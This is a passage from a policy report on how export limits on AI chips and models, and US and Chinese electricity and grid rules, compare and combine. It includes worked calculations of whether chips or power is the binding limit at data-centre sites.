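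The estimated amount needed then fell by up to 90 percent within weeks. PJM had first aimed to buy 6,800 megawatts, but utilities in its region lowered their forecasts for large loads, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said the purchase could be as small as 630 megawatts (Howland, 2026, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). Committing other customers to paying for the first estimate would therefore have been very risky.

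In an unusual filing at FERC in October, the Energy Department argued that PJM should continuously track which projects open and which ones developers delay, shrink or cancel, as Howland reports in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (2026). PJM could then charge the cost of new power plants to the customers responsible for them.

In an emergency, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act also lets the energy secretary order a power plant to run or direct other steps to keep the grid supplied. An order that conflicts with environmental law expires after 90 days, but the secretary can renew it. Since May 2025 Wright has repeatedly used this power to keep old plants open, including the Eddystone plant in PJM's territory. During a winter storm in January 2026, he authorised the Texas grid operator and PJM to call on backup generators at data centres and other large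 sites.

Such orders can take effect within hours, faster than any grid study. But they only keep existing plants running or reduce demand for a short time, and do not provide the lines and power plants that new data centres need. Critics also object that other customers pay to keep uneconomic plants open.

### The new permitting law

Congress tried to speed up construction with the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA). Senators introduced the bill on September 30, 2026, the Senate passed it on November 19, and President Trump signed it on December 3. It covers permits for energy, housing, mining and many other kinds of projects. CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law* describes it as the biggest overhaul of energy and infrastructure permitting in decades.

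Under the act, regional grid operators must plan new transmission lines together with power plant connections at least every two years, according to Orrick's *The President Signs Law to Speed Transmission Development, Shift Data Center Costs* (2026). The act also gives FERC more power to approve interstate lines and reduces courts' power to halt projects. These changes could eventually help data centres by getting more power onto the grid. At the end of 2025, power plants and batteries with a combined capacity of more than two million megawatts were seeking connections, although developers would not have built all of them.

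BAAJA's planning duties do not create a priority list of data centres. Dajani (2026), in *Data Center Power Under BAAJA*, argues that an early place in a utility's queue does not guarantee power, and that what a project contributes to the power system may matter more. A developer with its own new power plant may therefore be better placed than one that applied earlier but contributes nothing.

The act's rules for data centres, which it calls "computational loads", govern how costs are divided among electricity customers. Utilities must charge data centres more for transmission and use the money to reduce other customers' charges. Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA*, estimate that data centres could pay $55 billion towards transmission, $35 billion more than under existing policy. States can adopt further protections from a list in the act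 called the "Ratepayer Protection Floor".

Whether the protections will work depends largely on the states. Kolus, Gaffney and colleagues (2026) project in *The Impact of Permitting Reform on State-level Residential Electricity Prices and Bills* that the average household would save $41 to $66 in 2035, assuming data centres pay for all the costs they add to the grid. This assumption matters a great deal because they expect data centres to cause 61 to 70 percent of the growth in American electricity demand from 2025 to 2035. Kircher and Cha (2026) object in *BAAJA, data centers, and (un)affordability* that the bill gave FERC clear duties only on transmission, which makes up about 15 percent of a retail electricity bill, and mostly described voluntary steps for states on the rest. In states that do little, households could save less than the model suggests.

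Some states are acting on their own. In mid-2026, New Jersey's legislature passed a bill to protect other customers from the costs of data centres of 50 megawatts or more, including existing ones (Lutz, 2026, *New Jersey lawmakers send data center tariff bill to governor*).

Kircher and Cha also warn that higher grid charges could lead developers to burn gas on site instead. Elon Musk's company xAI used gas turbines in Memphis to start running its Colossus data centre before it had enough grid power. A developer with turbines can avoid much of the queue but still needs fuel and an air-pollution permit.

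### Nationality and AI purpose

American electricity rules sort projects mainly by size, location, cost and effect on reliability. The criteria Wilson and Li list for the June orders include peak demand, voltage, financial readiness, nearby generation and willingness to reduce consumption, but not the owner's nationality or the kind of AI the data centre will run. FERC's definition of a large load covers factories as well as data centres.

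A Chinese company that wanted to build a data centre in Virginia would face the same grid study as Google, and its place in the electricity queue would not depend on its ownership. The federal government can, however, block some foreign investments on security grounds. A developer also does not get power sooner by promising to use its chips for medical research instead of advertising.

BAAJA and the New Jersey bill treat data centres differently from other customers because of the costs they add to the grid, but neither BAAJA's cost rules nor New Jersey's size threshold distinguishes between kinds of AI. Two federal policies outside the connection rules come closest to giving AI preference. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up federal permits for data centres with more than 100 megawatts of new demand for AI work. The Energy Department has also offered some of its own land for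 AI data centres, and as the landowner it can choose its tenants. Neither policy gives a project firm service from a utility.

### Power and state planning in China

China has expanded its electricity supply much faster than the United States. It added about 430 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, compared with about 49 gigawatts in the United States. Much of that was solar and wind, which generate power only part of the time, so growth in electricity consumption is a fairer measure. China's consumption rose by roughly 630 terawatt-hours that year. All data centres in the United States used about 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

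Chinese officials also take a direct part in deciding where data centres go. In 2022 the government launched the "East Data, West Computing" programme and named eight regions as national computing hubs. Four are near the large population centres, and four are in Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou, where land and electricity are cheaper. In 2023 the government set a target for the hubs to receive at least 60 percent of the country's new computing capacity by 2025. State-owned companies run almost all of the grid, so officials can plan power lines and data centres together. BAAJA only begins to encourage such joint planning in the United States.

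Planning has not prevented waste. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025, citing Chinese media, that up to 80 percent of China's newly built computing resources were idle. Some local governments and investors had built data centres without customers, good chips or the skill to run the facilities. Remote sites can suit training but are less useful for services that must respond quickly to users on the coast.

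### Electricity discounts for Chinese chips

Some Chinese local governments use electricity prices to influence which chips companies buy. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had offered to cut large data centres' power bills by up to half if they used Chinese chips. Data centres with Nvidia's chips did not qualify. The discounts followed complaints from technology companies that domestic chips cost more to run. The newspaper reported that these chips used 30 to 50 percent more electricity than Nvidia's H20 to produce the same output.

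A 50 percent discount would more than cover that difference. If a job costs 100 yuan in electricity on H20s at the normal price, the same job on Chinese chips would cost 130 to 150 yuan without the discount and 65 to 75 yuan with it. A discount of 23 to 33 percent would make the electricity costs equal.

Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing. A $20,000 chip that draws one kilowatt, or two with cooling and other equipment, would use about 17,500 kilowatt-hours a year if it ran continuously. The Financial Times put the discounted price at around 0.4 yuan a kilowatt-hour. If that was half the normal price, the discount would save about $1,000 a year, or 5 percent of the price of the chip. That might influence a company choosing between similar chips, but it would hardly make up for a large gap in speed or for software that is harder to use.

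Direct orders probably have more effect than the discount. Reuters reported the same month that Beijing had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese chips, and that some unfinished projects had to remove foreign ones. Private companies have more choice, but they still need Beijing's permission to import H200s. For them, the discount mainly reduces the cost of switching to Chinese chips, which the government is already pressing them to do.

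## How limits on chips, models and electricity compare and combine

Officials designed the limits on chips, models and electricity separately, and each set of rules counts something different. The table compares the American versions.

| | Chips | Models | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials count | TPP, memory bandwidth and number of chips | Nothing so far; the June 2026 letter named two models and excluded people by nationality | Megawatts at one site |
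| Who must comply | Exporters and owners of foreign data centres | The developer, which then has to turn customers away | The data centre's developer and its utility |
| Who decides | BIS, and for large decisions the president | The Commerce Secretary, or the developer under its own terms | Utilities, grid operators, state regulators and FERC |
| Legal basis | Export Control Reform Act and the EAR | The same, though lawyers dispute whether they cover hosted models | Federal Power Act and state utility law |
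| Time to take effect | Months to years, as existing chips age | Hours | Years for a new connection, hours for an emergency order |
| Ease of reversal | BIS can allow sales again quickly but cannot recall chips | A developer can restore access in a day, but nobody can recall published weights | Slow, because lines take years to build and last for decades |
| How it leaks | Smuggling, foreign rentals, Chinese-made chips | False accounts, distillation, rival open models | Gas turbines on site, or building elsewhere |
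| What it separates | Mainly countries | Users, by nationality or company | Projects |

Mistakes last longer under some of these controls than others. When Commerce lifted the June directive after 18 days, customers regained access to the same models, running on the same chips. If BIS wrongly approves a chip sale, the buyer keeps the chips for their working life. If BIS wrongly refuses a sale, it can approve one later, but the buyer has lost the computing it would have done in the meantime.

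### Calculating which limit binds

A chip does no computing without electricity, and a grid connection does none without chips. At any one site, therefore,

> Chips running = the smaller of (chips available) and (power available ÷ power per chip, including cooling)

A data center needs much more power per chip than the chip's data sheet lists. Epoch AI estimates that the other parts of a server multiply a chip's power by 1.53, network switches and other computing equipment by a further 1.14, and cooling and electrical losses by 1.4 at peak. The combined multiplier is 2.44, so an H100 rated at 700 watts needs about 1.7 kilowatts.

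Newer chips need more electricity. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) describes the first cluster at SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis, which had about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200s, a version of the B200. The computing equipment drew 239 megawatts, or 2.2 kilowatts a chip, and cooling raises that to about 3 kilowatts. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that a building in Inner Mongolia will hold about 76,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips and add 135 megawatts of computing equipment. With the same allowance for cooling, each chip would need about 2.5 kilowatts, though the region's cold air may lower that.

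The next table applies the formula to a hypothetical American operator and to DeepSeek's planned site in Inner Mongolia. DeepSeek wants to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs there, according to TechNode (2026). The whole project is planned to draw power on a gigawatt scale, assumed here to mean 1,000 megawatts.

| | American operator | DeepSeek's planned site |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | GB200 | Ascend 950DT |
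| Power per chip, with cooling | 3 kW | 2.5 kW |
| Chips available | 150,000 | 160,000 |
| Power available | 300 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Chips the power could run | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| **Chips running** | **100,000** | **160,000** |
| Running after adding 50,000 chips | 100,000 | 210,000 |
| Running after adding 150 MW | 150,000 | 160,000 |

The American operator already has 50,000 idle chips, so it gains nothing from more. More electricity would not help DeepSeek, because its 160,000 chips need only 400 megawatts at 2.5 kilowatts each. TechNode reports that the schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make. Using the full gigawatt would take 400,000 chips, more than the roughly 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026.

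The formula works for a single site, but not for a country's total chips and power. Suppose one site has 100,000 chips and power for 50,000, while another has 50,000 chips and power for 100,000. The country has 150,000 chips and enough power for all of them, but only 100,000 can run, 50,000 at each site. Similarly, Beijing's import policy kept the H200s stored in Hong Kong from being used where there was spare electricity, in Inner Mongolia.

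Even a chip that has power may sit idle. Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, said at an event in November 2026 that China has both a surplus and a shortage of computing power, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026). Experts at the same event described idle capacity that was the wrong chip model, in the wrong region or available at the wrong time of day. The formula therefore gives the maximum computing power that can run, which may be more than customers use.

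### Weaker chips and higher power use

Chip counts also don't measure how much work each chip does. A GB200 does about five times as much 8-bit arithmetic as a 950DT while drawing only a fifth more power. A developer who has to use weaker chips needs more of them, and therefore more electricity, for the same job. Epoch AI's figures for two sites, which cover computing equipment but not cooling, show the size of the effect.

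| Site and chips | H100-equivalents | Power (MW) | kW per H100-equivalent | MW needed to match Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (B200 and B300) | 1,112,000 | 946 | 0.85 | 946 |
| Huawei Horinger, August 2026 (Ascend 910B and 910C) | 81,000 | 170 | 2.1 | 2,330 |
| Horinger's next new building, projected (Ascend 950DT) | 37,000 | 135 | 3.6 | 4,060 |

Huawei's newer chip, the 950DT, is projected to need more power than the company's older chips for the same arithmetic, but this measure ignores memory, where the 950DT is relatively strong. Even on the better of the Huawei figures, Huawei needs about two and a half times as much power as SpaceXAI for the same arithmetic. Linking more chips also requires more switches and optical equipment, which use additional power.

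China can supply the extra electricity but cannot yet make enough chips. Matching Colossus 2's computing power would take about 2.2 million of Huawei's 950DT chips, roughly seven times the number Huawei is expected to make in 2026. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the Horinger site, one of China's largest, has about 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing power.

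The American operator in the example is limited by power, so it would gain from more efficient chips but not from more GB200s. Nvidia claims its new Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Blackwell. If that holds in practice, the operator could get several times as much computing from the same 300 megawatts by replacing its chips. A buyer short of power therefore has a strong reason to want the newest chips, which the export rules keep from China.

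### What is scarce in China

According to *The Compute Coalition*, a paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, China can supply electricity and sites for all the chips it is likely to make. A rough calculation supports this. Chinese organisations had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside the country at the end of 2025. At Horinger's efficiency, these would draw a little over 5 gigawatts, including cooling. China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025 (Yew and Wen, 2026, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*), an average of about 1,200 gigawatts, so the chips would need less than half a percent of the country's output.

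Construction also appears to limit China less than chips do. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data centres in China, against 56 in the United States. Chinese builders routinely finish a 100-megawatt site in under a year, and many data centres have space to let while developers complain of too few chips. This vacancy is imperfect evidence of a chip shortage, because investors also built ordinary data centres that nobody wanted.

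Power can still delay individual projects. Sean (2026), in *China Mobile AI Cards*, a market newsletter, reports that only 13.6 percent of state-owned China Mobile's AI projects for the year were running and attributes the delays to the wait for substations. Yicai Global's *China's Power-Hungry AI Data Centers Could Help Ease Grid Strain, Experts Say* (2026) also reports that Chinese industry experts see mounting pressure on the grid. These local delays don't contradict Carnegie's judgment about the country as a whole.

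That judgment might need revising by 2030. In Epoch AI's most optimistic case, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, which would draw 35 to 53 gigawatts at Horinger's present efficiency. China plans to add 1,500 gigawatts of generating capacity between 2026 and 2030, an average of 300 a year, two-thirds of it renewable. China could probably run the chips, but they would use a noticeable share of the new supply.

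For now, easing the chip limit would greatly increase China's computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Running them would take about 5 gigawatts.

### What is scarce in the United States

The picture is less clear-cut for the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that it had about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing power in 2025, while China had 14 percent. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by then would need about 30 gigawatts, so the American share would need about 22. That is between 4 and 5 percent of average American electricity generation, roughly ten times the equivalent share in China.

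According to CEPA's commentary, electricity increasingly limits how far the United States can turn its money and engineering into working computers. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has called power his company's biggest problem, and Elon Musk has warned that American companies could soon have more chips than they can switch on (Rogelberg 2026, *Elon Musk warns the U.S. could soon be producing more chips*). OpenAI speaks of an "electron gap" with China. These companies know their own operations, but they also want faster permits and new power plants, which gives them a reason to emphasize the shortage.

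The Carnegie paper offers better evidence because it estimates the cost of delay. It models a 100-megawatt American data centre over twelve years and finds that opening a year late would cost about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of the centre's value, while doubling the price of electricity would cost $441 million. On these figures, developers lack quick connections to power and would gladly pay more for them. The model rests on many assumptions about future revenue, but its ranking of delay as costlier than doubled electricity prices fits how companies behave.

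SpaceXAI, for example, put gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi to power Colossus 2. Workers began clearing the land in February 2025, and the first 239 megawatts of computing equipment were running by October. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that on-site power can save a year or more, although large turbines now take two to three years to arrive and GE Vernova, a leading manufacturer, is sold out through 2028. As turbines become harder to get, the wait for a grid connection will constrain new data centers more.

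Data centre operators usually take delivery of chips near the end of construction, so a late substation can postpone a chip order without leaving chips idle in a warehouse. Chips are scarce in the United States too, because TSMC's capacity remains tight. Some operators may have a grid connection but be waiting for Nvidia chips, while others have an allocation of chips but no connection. The evidence suggests that power increasingly determines how fast American data centres expand, but it does not show that power is the only limit.

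The Carnegie paper estimates that a large project in the United Arab Emirates takes about 22 months from approval to operation, against 24 in the United States, partly because officials can tell state-owned utilities to put AI first. This estimate leaves out the effects of the war with Iran. The government can supply electricity quickly but depends mainly on Washington for chips, so chip licences give the United States a lot of bargaining power there.

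### What a model control changes

A control on models does not appear in the formula because it changes who benefits from computing power without changing the amount. Suppose a developer uses 40,000 of its 100,000 chips to answer foreign customers. If the government bars those customers, the developer still has all 100,000 chips and the electricity to run them. It can use the 40,000 to serve American customers or train its next model, or rent them to another company.

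The amount of computing power may also change over several years, since a developer that loses foreign revenue can afford fewer chips. The benefit can also go to companies the government did not intend to help. After the June 2026 directive, some American companies turned to Chinese models with published weights. They can run these models on Nvidia chips in the United States, which spreads the use of Chinese developers' work.

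Hosted models have the opposite effect when governments do not restrict them, because a company in Beijing can then benefit from American chips and electricity. Chip controls do not affect this benefit, but model controls could end it quickly.

### Whether chip controls are the base layer

People often treat chip controls as the foundation of AI policy, and limits on models and electricity as additions to it. One reason is that every model needs chips for training and use. Another is that chips are easier to withhold than data, algorithms or trained models, as Sastry and colleagues argue.

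The effect of withholding chips also builds up. If a country receives 100,000 fewer chips each year and chips last five years, it is 500,000 short by the fifth year, and one year of larger deliveries won't make up the difference. The disadvantage can compound, because a developer with more computing power can build better models, earn more from them and use them in its research. But the same argument applies to electricity. A country that builds too few power lines for a decade can't catch up in a year, and power lines outlast many generations of chips.

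Published weights weaken the claim most for small users. The ten H100s needed to load a model with 750 billion weights draw only about 17 kilowatts, including cooling. An army laboratory can get that many chips and that much power without smuggling in a whole cluster or needing a new substation. Someone still had to train the model on a large cluster, but not necessarily the user or anyone in the user's country. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates the G7 and its partners as dominant in semiconductors but only level with China in AI models. China's best models trail on most tests, so "level" is generous, but the difference between the two ratings is still hard to explain if chips decide everything.

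Rented chips are part of the explanation. In September 2026 Everlyn and colleagues expected the data-centre capacity that large Chinese internet companies lease abroad to double by 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts. If the companies used it all for AI, it could power more than a million Blackwell chips, on top of those they rent from Western cloud companies. The November rule on remote access makes the forecast doubtful. The Bureau of Industry and Security presented that rule as bringing remote access into line with its controls on chip shipments, in effect admitting that controlling who possesses the chips had not been enough.

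Renting chips abroad nevertheless works only as long as whoever holds them, the host government and the US government all allow it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that a government can tax and inspect a data centre on its own soil, while a country that depends on foreign ones may lose access in a crisis. Moonshot's abandoned deal in Indonesia is an example.

AI computing requires chips, but controlling them does not by itself determine how much computing power a country has. Chips limit China more tightly than electricity does, and the controls act directly on that limit. In the United States, the benefit of the controls depends partly on the grid. Each chip that BIS keeps out of China reduces Chinese computing power, but it adds to American computing power only if an American buyer has the electricity to run it.
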